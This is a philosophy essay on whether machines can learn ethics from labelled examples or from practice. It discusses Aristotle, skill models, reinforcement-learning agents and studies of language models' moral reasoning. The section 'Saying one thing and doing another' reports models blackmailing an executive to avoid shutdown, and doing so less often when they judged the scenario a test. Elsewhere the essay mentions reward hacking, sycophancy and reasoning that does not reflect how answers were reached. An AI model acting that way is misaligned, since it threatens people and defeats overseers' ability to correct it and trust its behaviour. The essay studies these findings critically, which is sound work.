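In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compared becoming good to learning a craft. He wrote that people become just by doing just acts, just as they become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre. This seems circular, because only a just person could do a just act. He replied that a beginner can do the right thing by luck or with a teacher's help, as a pupil can write a correct sentence from dictation. With enough practice, the beginner comes to do just acts knowingly and from a settled character.

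He also remarked that young people lack practical wisdom because it concerns particular cases, which people come to know only through experience. In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) apply this to machines and conclude that no machine could act morally before learning from realistic data.

Practice may also change what a person notices. Jackson (2016), in *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education*, draws on Dewey's idea that habits organise perception even when nobody is acting on them. Someone who walks and someone who uses a wheelchair will find different parts of the same street within reach, even while both sit still. Jackson thinks kindness works the same way. Children at his church raise money to buy livestock for poor families, which requires finding out what the families need and which animals would help. Other people approve or object, and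 he thinks the children become readier to see what kindness calls for elsewhere. If he is right, a learner that never acts will be worse at noticing too. But he only sketches how this could happen and gives no evidence that the children notice more afterwards.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages through which practice turns a beginner into an expert. They worked mostly from examples such as chess and driving, and around 1990 applied the same stages to ethics. The driving examples in the table follow theirs, and the doctor who has to give bad news is an added illustration.

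| Stage | Learning to drive | Learning to give bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear at a fixed speed | Names the illness in the first minute, as the handbook advises |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine | Also notices when a patient has stopped listening |
| Competent | Chooses a goal, such as saving time, and plans for it | Decides that the patient must leave knowing the next step, and plans for it |
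| Proficient | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake | Sees that the patient fears pain more than death, then thinks what to say |
| Expert | Lifts a foot off the accelerator without deciding to | Pulls up a chair and waits |

On this account, experts in ordinary conditions neither apply rules nor weigh reasons. The brothers tested this by having a chess master, Julio Kaplan, add up numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The brothers thought that asking an expert for her rules only makes her recite the ones she used as a beginner.

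The philosopher Julia Annas also treats virtue as a skill, but she disagrees about the role of reasons. She distinguishes skills from routines, such as driving the same way to work every day. In her view, someone learning a skill has to want to improve, and has to understand what she is doing and why well enough to explain it to another person. A pianist who could only copy her teacher's performance would not yet have the skill.

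The chess experiment supports the Dreyfus brothers' account of what happens during the act, but it does not show that Kaplan could not have explained his moves later. Annas's view requires only that experts can explain their actions afterwards. This requirement also suits morality better than chess, because moral choices can wrong people, and the resident's daughter may reasonably ask Dana why she said nothing. In the brothers' favour, many people who are trusted in a crisis explain their actions poorly.

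If the Dreyfus brothers are right, a network that acts well but can't give reasons may lack nothing that a human expert has, whereas if Annas is right, it lacks a large part of the skill. A language model can give fluent reasons, but they may have little to do with what caused its behaviour. Any wish it has to improve also comes from its developers' training. Both sides agree, though, that people acquire the skill by practising it.

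### What a labelling network has practised

One objection to training networks on moral verdicts is that they learn to judge actions without ever acting. Guarini's network gave one number for each case and Delphi gave a few words, but neither did anything to anyone. A child learns not to push people by pushing someone and seeing what happens.

The objection is easy to overstate. Delphi's weights contain no statements, so what it has learned is better described as a skill than as a set of true statements. Churchland thought of virtues as skills partly because he thought of trained networks as having skills. But Delphi's skill is in judging, and a good judge may not act well, just as a restaurant critic may be unable to cook.

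Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, argues that Guarini's work shows how a network can process moral data but offers little guidance on making an agent that behaves well in any way other than by classifying. He adds that moral ability depends on non-moral abilities. For example, a person must be able to swim to be brave enough to save a drowning man, and a self-driving car with faulty brakes cannot avoid a collision, however well it judges collisions.

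The difference between judging and acting matters more for some acts than for others. Giving back a wallet takes almost no skill once you have decided to do it, and a system that ranks patients for a transplant has acted as soon as it has judged. Comforting a friend, however, takes a lot of skill even after you have decided to do it.

A network trained to judge acts can also be used to choose them. One program proposes many possible acts, the network judges them, and the machine does one that the network approves. This works less well than the network's test score suggests. Suppose the network judges 95% of good acts and 95% of bad acts correctly, and the first program proposes 100 acts, of which 10 are good. On average, the network approves 9.5 of the good acts and 4.5 of the bad ones, so a machine that picked at random from the approved acts would do something bad about 32% of the time.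 This rate rises as good acts become rarer among the proposals, and a beginner's proposals are mostly bad, while someone with practice seldom thinks of bad acts at all.

The objection fits language models poorly, because talking to people is a way of treating them well or badly. Post-training on scored answers is therefore learning by doing, but the scores don't reflect most of the consequences. If a model persuades a woman to confront her sister, the score depends on how the advice reads, and it isn't lowered if the sisters have stopped speaking three weeks later.

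### Agents on an island

Other researchers have tried to train programs by having them act. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, much as Greene's rat learned from cheese to turn right in the red room. Berberich and Diepold see this method as a natural fit with Aristotle's ethics, because the learner improves by acting in a world it knows imperfectly.

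In Stenseke's design for such a learner, an input network first identifies the kind of situation the agent is in, for instance one that calls for courage. It passes the case to a separate network for that virtue, which chooses an act. An outcome network then works out what the act led to. Finally, a reward system makes the virtue network more or less likely to choose that act again, depending on whether the agent now has more of what it is supposed to pursue. Stenseke takes this goal from Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, a flourishing life, but in the machine it is only a quantity to increase, such as praise from others.

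In the simplest version, a virtue is represented by a single number between −1 and 1. For courage, −1 is cowardice and 1 is recklessness, which follows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices.

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) note in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* that the design has since been run in a simulation set in BridgeWorld, a central island with four others around it. A hundred agents live on the central island and have to cross bridges to find food, which grows on one outer island at a time. On each crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the sea, and only another agent can rescue it. Agents can also lie about where the food is and choose whether to share it.

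Rescue shows how the virtues work. The program draws a random strength for the current, between −1 and 1, and an agent jumps in to save another if its courage is higher than that number. The program then draws a second number from the same range. If it is higher than the current's strength, both agents live, and if not, both drown. In a current of 0.4, a rescue therefore succeeds 30% of the time. A successful rescue saves one life and a failed one loses the rescuer's, so on average rescues save more lives than they lose only when the current is below 0. If the aim is to save lives, the best courage is about 0, midway between cowardice and recklessness.

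Each agent started with random virtues and adjusted them by 0.1 after each response, according to its reward. The simulation compared three rewards. Selfish agents gained by ignoring others and lost by helping. A second group gained from praise and lost from blame. A third group had a mixture of selfish and selfless aims. Another version let agents copy a "moral exemplar", another agent with the same kind of reward and a higher score. The table gives average death rates over ten runs of 1,000 simulated days, on a scale where agents that learned nothing score 100.

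| Reward | Learning from own acts | Also copying exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 124 | 166 |
| Praise and blame | 90 | 93 |
| Selfish and selfless | 75 | 74 |

With the mixed reward, agents learned by acting, and fewer died. Praise and blame did little good. The 10-point improvement was smaller than the usual variation of about 21 points between runs of agents that learned nothing. Praise encouraged agents to give away food they needed and to jump into hopeless currents. A child who cared only about approval might go wrong in the same way, and something similar happens when a language model learns to flatter from ratings.

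The selfish group that copied its exemplars ranked lowest on morality. Its agents learned by doing and from the most successful members of their community, and this learning made them deadlier.

In BridgeWorld, which is very simple, the program told each agent which virtue a situation called for, so the agents did not have to learn to recognize it. In Stenseke's full design, the input network would have to learn this, and he suggests training it on labelled moral situations. The first stage of learning would then depend on the labels that learning by doing was meant to replace.

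### A border post

Vishwanath and colleagues propose role-playing video games as a richer environment. In *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer in a fictional country who checks documents and earns a salary for correct decisions. The salary pays for rent, food and heating, and if the money runs out, members of the officer's family fall ill and die. Some travellers offer bribes. After about 30 travellers, a spy asks to be let in to help overthrow the corrupt government.

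In the game, the player makes many small decisions without being told that any of them is a dilemma, and their combined effect becomes clear later. This is closer to Dana's afternoon than a story that ends with a question. In the simplified version that Vishwanath and colleagues describe, the agent can be at the office, a restaurant or home, and can choose whether to admit a traveller, take a bribe, feed the family or heat the home.

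If salary were the only reward, the agent would learn to take every bribe that paid. So the designers would also specify how they want the agent to behave, for instance honestly 95% of the time, and subtract a penalty when it departs from that. With only two actions, taking a bribe and refusing it, the agent would maximise

$$J = bq - \lambda(q - 0.05)^2$$

where *q* is how often it takes bribes, *b* is what a bribe is worth, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. The best value of *q* is 0.05 + *b*/2λ. With λ at 10 and a bribe worth 1, the agent settles on taking 10% of bribes. If the bribe is worth 5, it takes 30%, and at 19 it takes all of them. Its honesty has a price, which the designers set when they chose λ. (Some people's honesty does too, but we don't usually call them honest.)

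The proposal doesn't include a trained agent. A similar method has worked in finance, where two of the same researchers rewarded several programs for profit but gave them different preferences among investments. One modelled on a conscientious personality preferred property, and one modelled on an extravert preferred shares. Designers can therefore give programs with the same goal different habits, but the finance work doesn't show that a habit formed at the border post would appear anywhere else. Vishwanath and colleagues say the agent would not understand what a family or a border is, and they think it doesn't need to.

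They also like games in which the player can go back in time and choose again. That is an excellent way to learn, but it leaves out what happens when a mistake can't be undone. A girl who has broken her friend's arm, for example, has to find out what apologising is like.

### Who sets the reward

In all these systems, somebody other than the learner decides what counts as success. Stenseke leaves the choice to developers and says he has no definite answer to whether they will choose well. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* favours bottom-up learning because any one set of moral rules is hard to define and risky to impose, yet its agents also act on moral rewards that the researchers defined beforehand. Berberich and Diepold say that the moral standards for machines must come from humans.

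When a machine learns by doing, the question of whose morality it learns remains, but it moves from the examples to the reward, where it may be harder to see. Anybody can read a Norm Bank judgement and object to it. A reward that adds up salary and a penalty looks like a technical setting, and its moral content shows only in what the agent ends up doing. An agent can also collect the reward in ways its designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent rewarded with praise might learn to be kind only when watched.

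A child learns that she has done wrong from her brother's tears as well as from her parents. Berberich and Diepold similarly propose three sources for a machine's reward: other people's reactions, reflection on its own past acts, and watching good people. Reflection would help only if the machine judged its acts by some standard other than the reward it had already received. Someone also has to decide who the good people are, and in BridgeWorld they were whoever scored highest.

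Stenseke considers letting a machine revise its own goal, as people sometimes do. He imagines Ewa, who wants fame and fortune until a wise elder convinces her that she is neglecting love and friendship. She can hardly have judged the change by her old values, since by those values the elder was wrong. Stenseke is wary of giving machines this freedom, because they might revise their goals away from ours. But a learner that can never revise its goal is stuck with its designers' mistakes, as Huckleberry Finn would have been stuck with what he had learned about Jim if he couldn't revise it.

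### What experience costs

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) also argues mathematically that virtue is hard to learn from experience, using theorems about how much any learner can get from a limited number of examples. By one of these, the No Free Lunch theorem, no learning method beats another on average over every pattern the world could have. A learner can therefore do well only by assuming that some patterns are more likely than others.

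A formula from the same theory shows how much an assumption is worth. Suppose that a learner picks, from a fixed list of possible rules, one that fits every example so far, and that the true rule is on the list. The number of examples that will suffice is

$$n = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

where |*H*| is the number of rules on the list, ε is the share of new cases that the learner may get wrong, and δ is the chance it may take of doing worse than that.

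In the earlier example, acts have ten features, each present or absent, and ε and δ are now both set at 5%. If any way of sorting the 1,024 kinds of act into right and wrong might be the true one, the list has 2 to the power 1,024 rules, and the formula gives about 14,300 examples. If the learner assumes that only two of the ten features matter, without knowing which two, the list shrinks to at most 720 rules and the number of examples to about 190. But if a third feature also matters, the learner can't find the true rule from any number of examples, because that rule is not on its list.

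The formula applies to a learner, like Delphi, whose examples come with the right answers. Learning by acting is harder. Stenseke points out that the learner may have no examples except the ones it produces, that an immediate reward can mislead it about long-term results, and that it has to choose between trying something new and doing what has worked so far. Some mistakes are also too harmful to make even once. A robot lifeguard that learned entirely by trial and error would have to let people drown before it learned to save them. This is a strong reason to teach by examples first, as parents do when they warn children about roads and stoves instead of letting them learn from experience.

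Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. But similar limits would apply to people if their minds work by computation, and we don't expect people to be morally perfect. He also notes that networks often learn much better in practice than the theory can explain, so we can conclude little from these results about whether a good enough machine is possible. He thinks the difficulty is justifying the assumptions that make learning possible, which come from the people who build the system.

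The theorem applies to a child as much as to a network, so both need assumptions, but the child's are more likely to match those of the people around her.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Practice at moral judgment does not seem to make professors of ethics behave better than other professors. In 2014 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust published a survey comparing 198 ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. The ethicists had stricter opinions on some of the eight issues it covered, but did not behave clearly better on any of them. For example, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, against 19% of the professors outside philosophy, but the ethicists were not clearly less likely to have eaten some at their last evening meal. Much of the evidence is self-reported, so the real gap between opinion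 and behavior could be larger.

Sometimes a small pressure, such as being late, is enough to keep people from doing what they think is right. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students across a campus to give a short talk. Each passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who had been told they were late. Some students were going to speak about the Good Samaritan, but this made no clear difference to whether they helped. The percentages are rough with only 40 students, but it is hard to believe that the hurried ones thought helping was wrong.

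Researchers have begun to look for the same gap in language models. In 2025 Hua Shen, Nicholas Clark and Tanushree Mitra combined 12 countries with 11 social topics to make 132 situations. They asked models how far they agreed with each of 56 values in each situation, then had them choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The models' choices often failed to match the values they had stated, and the size of the mismatch varied with the country, the topic and the model. The models were still answering questions, though, and did not carry out the actions they chose.

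Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic came closer to testing conduct by giving 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model reads that an executive is going to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and several models from other companies did so in most of theirs. Some models correctly wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then sent the message anyway.

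The researchers also ran a version in which the model first considered whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. A plain question about what one ought to do looks very much like a test, so a good answer may be poor evidence of how a model behaves in situations that don't look like tests.

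The researchers contrived the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, and newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested. But the general problem has persisted. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents in which their agents did things they were not authorised to do.

A network can easily develop this kind of mismatch. A model may have learned to answer questions about blackmail from one set of examples and to write emails from another. Unless something in training connects the two, improving one may not improve the other. In the two-feature program, an example that lacks a feature doesn't change that feature's weight, and "somebody is asking me about this" could be such a feature.

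People also act against their own judgements. The student who hurried past the groaning man may feel ashamed that evening and stop the next time. Aristotle would advise him to practise stopping. Developers can do something similar by putting a model into many situations like the one with the executive and rewarding what it does as well as what it says. If they reward it only for matching its words to its actions, it could learn to stop calling blackmail wrong instead of learning not to blackmail.

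## Does it matter whether the learner cares?

Someone who has properly learned not to blackmail people cares about what blackmail would do to the victim, so he would refuse even if nobody could find out. Children seem to develop this concern along with their moral judgements, and in simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, a learner who came to love somebody changed her moral principles to match. Several philosophers think that a network trained on moral examples can acquire the judgements but never the concern, and that this is the difference that matters between the network and a human learner.

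Some writers on machine ethics call a cash machine implicitly ethical because it gives every customer the right money, which is consistent with honesty. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object that this stretches the word "ethical", and compare the mistake to a child calling a cuddly toy good. They argue that a politician may give to the poor out of kindness or for publicity, but a cash machine can only follow its program, so "reliable" describes it better than "honest". They think the objection also applies to more adaptable machines, because designers still choose the goal and leave the machine to find the means.

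Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the strongest version of the view that a moral agent must be able to feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without feeling pleasure, pain or guilt. Véliz argues that it would not be a moral agent, because moral agents act for moral reasons, and understanding the reason not to hurt someone requires knowing from experience what pain is. In her view, something that feels nothing can only have values as items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. She admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but thinks the burden of proof is on those who say they do.

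This is an argument about agency, since a zombie by definition does whatever a person would do. Véliz also makes a claim about competence, that nothing without feelings could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. Her own thought experiment makes this hard to accept, because a moral zombie would notice every problem a person notices and respond in the same way. She could reply that an adequate response has to come from the right reasons, but that is again a claim about agency. Her point about pain is also weakened by the fact that people born unable to feel physical pain can still learn from a child's screams that burning the child is wrong. They do know other kinds of suffering, so the example doesn't refute her.

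### Adam's decision

In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow draws on Raimond Gaita's work to reach a similar conclusion from the way people make moral decisions. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car crash. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in worse health. Zack spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and can't decide. He then hears of an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of experts. He follows its advice and sleeps well.

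Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage repayments, and Charles, who lets a reliable mechanic decide how to fix his car. Brian and Charles are being sensible. Adam has also taken expert advice, but he seems shallow.

Sparrow's explanation is that Adam's dilemma belongs to Adam. Anyone good at arithmetic could solve Brian's problem for him, but Adam's decision depends partly on his character and his life with his father. If he later thinks he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for his own choice, whatever the app recommended. Sparrow still holds that ethics is more than a matter of opinion, because Adam can't make his decision right by approving of it, and he would have nothing to agonise over if all answers were equally good.

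The force of a moral claim also depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. A sum is correct no matter who works it out, but a woman who once had to make this decision about her own father can tell Adam something that a stranger using the same words cannot. Sparrow remarks that a sentiment can be profound when it comes from a moral exemplar and banal when it is printed on a tea towel. A machine has not lived a life that could show it understands what is at stake, and it has no face or voice that would let people tell whether it is serious or glib. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish.

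He therefore calls it a "non-starter" to teach a machine ethics from a collection of moral claims, whether they come from textbooks or from people's responses to dilemmas. He also thinks remorse makes no sense in a machine, so its decisions are never decisions *for it*. At most, he thinks, engineers could build a shallow imitation of ethics.

Most of this concerns agency. Sparrow accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences, and that designers can make it better at reaching the goals they set. But his claim about training goes too far. If Adam's decision can be right or wrong regardless of what he thinks of it, then a verdict in a training set can be right or wrong regardless of who gave it, and a network could learn to give right verdicts from a good collection of them. The network's lack of authority would be a reason for Adam not to let it decide for him, but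 not a reason to think its answer mistaken. Sparrow could reply that the right answer depends partly on Adam's life, which no general collection contains. In that case the network lacks information, and Adam could supply some of it.

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) changes the story roughly as follows. Hal is a machine that has observed Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, and time is running out. He realises that nobody knew his father better than he did and that nobody knows him better than Hal, so he asks Hal which choice would best fit his values and his father's. He accepts that he is still responsible. Gogoshin expects readers to find nothing wrong with this, and many will probably agree. But Hal's advice is only as good as Adam's values. If Adam had always cared most about his inheritance, Hal would take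 that into account too.

Gogoshin also points out that people do wrong more often through selfishness, impulse or inattention than because they don't know what is right. On this view, machines may follow their own advice more easily than people do, and may not need remorse to be moved by what matters. The models that called blackmail unethical and then sent the blackmail message anyway are evidence against the claim about advice. Remorse also affects how people behave. Imagining the guilt deters them from some bad acts, and feeling it makes them less likely to repeat others. A machine that acts without supervision would need something with the same effects, though it might not have to feel anything.

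### Good habits and practical wisdom

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons put feelings aside and ask whether a machine could judge well enough. For Aristotle, full virtue requires both good habits and practical wisdom, the ability to see what to do in a particular situation. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that a network trained on many praiseworthy decisions could acquire the equivalent of good habits. Habits are regular, and networks learn regularities, such as that a certain response is probably right in a certain kind of situation. They call this "nice teenager level" morality, after the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's remark that nice adolescents want to do right but can't yet reliably tell what that is.

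In their view, practical wisdom takes more than learning additional regularities, because circumstances keep changing and a wise person has to know when to break a rule and which of two values matters more this time. The only general rule is to do what a wise person would do, which doesn't tell a programmer what to implement. In one of their examples, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then gets a chance to fulfill a lifelong wish to see the band Primus, which would keep him away overnight. Some adults would forgive him for going. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and they expect a network to be just as rigid.

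Groff and Symons doubt that more training would help. A hospital's network might learn respect for each patient from one set of examples and fairness between patients from another. It would then need further examples to learn which to follow when the two conflict, and something would have to rank that lesson against others. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow learned to follow 19 rules fairly reliably, but Groff and Symons say it could not settle conflicts between the rules.

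If the examples are verdicts on the conflicts themselves, there is no need for ever more training sets. Suppose a program rates the seriousness of a broken promise and the importance of what the person gains, each out of 10, then subtracts the second number from the first and multiplies by 0.5. With 2 for the geraniums and 8 for the concert, the score is −3, which the sigmoid turns into a 0.05 probability that going is wrong. If the colleague had instead left a diabetic cat that needed injections, rated 9, the score would be 0.5 and the probability 0.62. Training on verdicts can set such weights. Guarini's network learned to weigh killing against escape from a burden in much this way, without separate training in ranking.

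This doesn't show that the weights would give the right answer in a case unlike any of the examples. McDowell's example of the pupil raises the same difficulty about every learner. Groff and Symons could add that practical wisdom is by definition a power that no regularity can describe. On that definition, a network that always gave a wise adult's answers would still lack practical wisdom, but nobody who relied on those answers would be worse off.

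Their argument concerns competence, and it is useful because it predicts particular mistakes. They expect machines to share adolescents' black-and-white thinking, neglect of wider consequences and vulnerability to peer pressure. The sycophancy of language models looks a lot like giving in to peer pressure. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on Aristotle being right, and that a Kantian or a utilitarian would have little reason to accept it.

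### Giving weight without feeling

Railton agrees that loyalty, guilt, forgiveness and empathy greatly improve people's life together under shared norms, but he thinks such a life is possible without them. An agent needs to represent what others want and know, predict how its actions will affect them, make commitments and hold itself to them. People could then negotiate terms with it that both sides would keep for mutual benefit. The agent would also have to give other people's goals *intrinsic* weight, counting them for their own sake.

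The model of Ana and her cousin suggests what such a weight might be. If Ana multiplies a stranger's gain by 0.1 when she decides whether to help, her choice will be the same whether or not she feels any warmth. Véliz would call this a number on a list, and she may be right about agency. Competence depends more on whether the weight is intrinsic. A con artist is considerate only while it benefits them. A machine that gave weight to people's wishes only to earn approval could likewise behave perfectly under supervision and badly without it. So competence may require caring, in the sense of giving others intrinsic weight, even if it doesn't require feeling.

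Railton's comparison of unfeeling machines with universities and governments gives him less support than it seems to, because people with feelings run those organizations. A company may withdraw a dangerous toy because one of its employees couldn't bear the thought of an injured child. Railton himself says that societies had to develop institutions to keep such organizations in check, and that this work is unfinished.

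### Can psychopaths tell us about machines?

Railton also suggests that ethical and general competence are linked, citing psychopaths' poor attention, impulse control and foresight. He adds that people with manipulative personalities are more likely to play trust games in the way economists call rational, yet no known community plays mostly that way, and the communities that cooperate best play that way least. Similarly, self-driving cars that shared their data would learn to drive safely faster than cars that each used their own data to gain an advantage. If ethical and general competence were also linked in machines, an uncaring machine would tend to be less capable.

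Part of the link may come from how psychopathy is diagnosed. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* quotes a summary of Hervey Cleckley's 1941 description, which includes failure to plan ahead and failure to learn from punishment along with a lack of guilt. If clinicians identify psychopaths partly by their poor planning, then that poor planning is weak evidence that a lack of concern causes it.

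Psychopaths can also be fairly good at moral classification. *Psychopaths and blame* describes an experiment in which Aharoni and colleagues asked people to sort offences into moral and conventional ones, a distinction that nursery-school children draw. The researchers told them that half the offences belonged in each group. People with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse, but those with high scores on the emotional component did worse. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers. The paper describes this as unsurprising, because an intelligent person can learn the patterns in how others use moral language. Language models learn moral classification in much the same way.

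Researchers disagree about why psychopaths act immorally. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, one explanation is that they can tell right from wrong but aren't motivated enough to act on that knowledge. A study of American online workers in *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their understanding of what society condemns and in what they personally find acceptable.

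This evidence gives some support to the view that people who lack concern for others judge unreliably, so concern may matter for competence. But the evidence applies only partly to machines. A psychopath lacks concern for others but still wants money, excitement or status, and these wants lead him to harm people. A program that marks spelling tests also lacks concern, but it has no such wants. The comparison fits better when a system pursues goals, and the models that resorted to blackmail behaved as if avoiding shutdown was one of their goals.

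The link with general ability carries over less well to models. A person's planning and concern develop in the same brain during childhood, so whatever disrupts one may disrupt the other. Developers train much of a model's ability and much of its conduct at different stages and on different material, so there is less reason to expect both to fail together. The blackmailing models, for example, were capable enough to find the affair in the emails and use it.

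### The language of mature morality

If a network can learn the patterns of moral language without caring, its explanations may be only well-chosen words. Kasat, Singh and colleagues investigated this in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (March 2026) by sorting models' explanations into Kohlberg's six stages. They gave six well-known dilemmas, such as Heinz and the drug, to 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models ranged in size from Ministral, with 8 billion weights, to systems with hundreds of billions. Each model answered every dilemma three times in each of three ways: directly, reasoning step by step, and playing the role of a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned the more than 600 answers to stages.

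| Stage | Models' answers | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The two highest stages account for 86% of the models' answers and about 20% of people's. Every model, even the smallest, averaged between stages 5 and 6. Asking models to play a philosopher raised the average only from 5.20 to 5.61, which could have been chance, and the averages for the six dilemmas ranged from 5.28 to 5.61. Some models, such as Llama 4 Scout, also gave explanations from the highest stages for choices that seemed to belong to stage 3 or 4, which Kasat and colleagues call moral decoupling. They propose that post-training rewards talk of rights, dignity and universal principles, so models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

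The results clearly show that the models use this language. Kasat and colleagues accept that their explanation is a hypothesis, because they examined only what the models wrote. They also acknowledge that the high scores may reflect the similarity between Kohlberg's highest stages and the aims of post-training. The models that assigned the stages had been through similar training, and no human scorers checked their scoring.

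The models' training data may also have included answers to the test. The Heinz dilemma is Kohlberg's own, and textbooks print sample answers to it for the different stages. Repeating one of these would be rhetoric, as Kasat and colleagues suspect, and Haas and colleagues would call it a facsimile, but the answer could have come from pre-training rather than post-training. As a partial check on the role of post-training, Kasat and colleagues point to a Qwen3 model specialised for programming, which they say had less moral post-training and scored lower. But their figures give it an average stage of 5.33, compared with 5.00 for a general Qwen3 model of nearly the same size. Testing one model before and after post-training would be a much better check.

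The comparison with people is also loose. Kasat and colleagues cite the 2018 Moral Machine experiment as one source for their human figures, but it asked people whom a driverless car should spare and did not score their reasons. They also treat the lack of a human-like progression through the stages as a sign that the reasoning isn't genuine, though a learner could reach mature reasoning by another route.

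They describe the models' answers to different dilemmas as logically indistinguishable because the stages hardly varied. But two answers can both appeal to universal rights and still disagree about whether Heinz should steal the drug. When nearly every answer falls in the top two of six stages, the stages can't show much about how the answers differ.

Decoupling, where a model's reasons don't match its choices, would be the most serious finding for competence because it makes the model hard to predict. However, Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can make the same choice for different reasons. Someone could approve of Heinz's theft because his wife's family would be angry if he let her die, or because life matters more than property. It is therefore unclear what makes a choice belong to stage 3. Even by this measure, reasons and choices were broadly aligned in most of the models.

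Kasat and colleagues cite stronger evidence that explanations can mislead. In a 2025 study, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 often wrote out reasoning that did not reflect how they had reached their answers. Haidt argues that people do something similar. However, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports finding moral concerns inside models. That finding and the effect of strengthening Llama's pattern for honesty suggest that what a model learns about morality can affect more than its vocabulary. None of this settles the agency question, because a pattern can change a model's behaviour without the model caring about anybody.

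Kasat and colleagues suggest testing models on dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer is wrong. For example, a confused patient refuses her insulin, and a carer can either speak eloquently about autonomy or ring the doctor. A model that had learned mostly rhetoric would tend to prefer the speech. Passing many such tests would be a reason to trust a model with patients, even if nobody knew whether it cared about them.

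## Do the differences undermine machine ethics built on examples?

Joris Graff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, doubts that better training could fix all the faults of trained networks. Drawing on McDowell and others influenced by Aristotle, he argues that people can learn from moral examples because they share a form of life, and that a machine without one is liable to generalise from the same examples in the wrong way. He thinks machines are unlikely to reach full moral competence, though they may do well enough in restricted areas of public morality.

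With the doubts about noticing and acting added, the sceptic's argument runs as follows:

1. To judge and act rightly in the open-ended range of situations that people meet, an agent needs to judge new cases consistently, notice what matters in them, and have the practical skill to act well.
2. Training on moral intuitions does not supply these abilities.
3. No further training of that kind would supply them.
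4. So the bottom-up approach cannot produce a machine with open-ended moral competence.

This argument is about competence, so it doesn't depend on whether machines can care about anyone. Without the claim about further training, it would show only that the bottom-up approach has failed so far.

### What open-ended competence requires

An agent that treated like cases differently, or missed what mattered in them, would make mistakes, so competence does require an agent to act consistently and sensitively. It is more doubtful that competence requires doing so in the way people do. A blind man who counts his steps may know his way around his house as well as his wife, who sees the stairs. McDowell explains people's agreement by their shared interests and reactions, but that doesn't rule out other ways of producing the same agreement.

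How much practical skill a machine needs depends on its job. A program that advises Dana to speak to Tom doesn't have to speak to Tom itself, though it needs some tact to advise her well. A robot that looked after Mr Osei would have to get him to take his tablets without frightening him.

### What training has supplied so far

There is good evidence that a network can score very well on moral examples without learning what makes the acts right or wrong. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* tested classifiers trained on Moral Stories, one of the collections in Delphi's training set, which were initially 99.8% accurate. Editing the situations so that the correct label changed, sometimes by altering only three to five words, lowered accuracy to as little as 51%, about what guessing would achieve with two labels. Adding wording that hinted at a particular label lowered it to 77%.

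A few words can change the moral judgment an act deserves. In an invented example, Ruth hands in a purse she found; in a second version, she hands it in without the cash. A classifier that had learned to approve of handing in purses would approve of both.

The evidence on language models is more mixed. In 2025, some models picked up less than lay people did from cluttered stories, but in 2026 newer models filtered out background noise well. Language models also learn many moral judgements in pre-training. The sceptic is probably right that training on verdicts alone does not supply the abilities on the list. But it is much less clear that pre-training and post-training together fail to supply them, because language models have each ability to some degree.

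### Could more of the same training supply the rest?

Stenseke's mathematical argument helps to distinguish a learner that has failed so far because it has had too few examples from one that cannot represent the right answer and so will fail however many examples it gets.

Large networks can represent a very wide range of patterns, so a sceptic has to show that the examples leave something out. Written verdicts may well omit important information. A sentence such as "he apologised to her" doesn't convey whether he was sneering. If the verdicts lack this information, more verdicts of the same sort would not add it.

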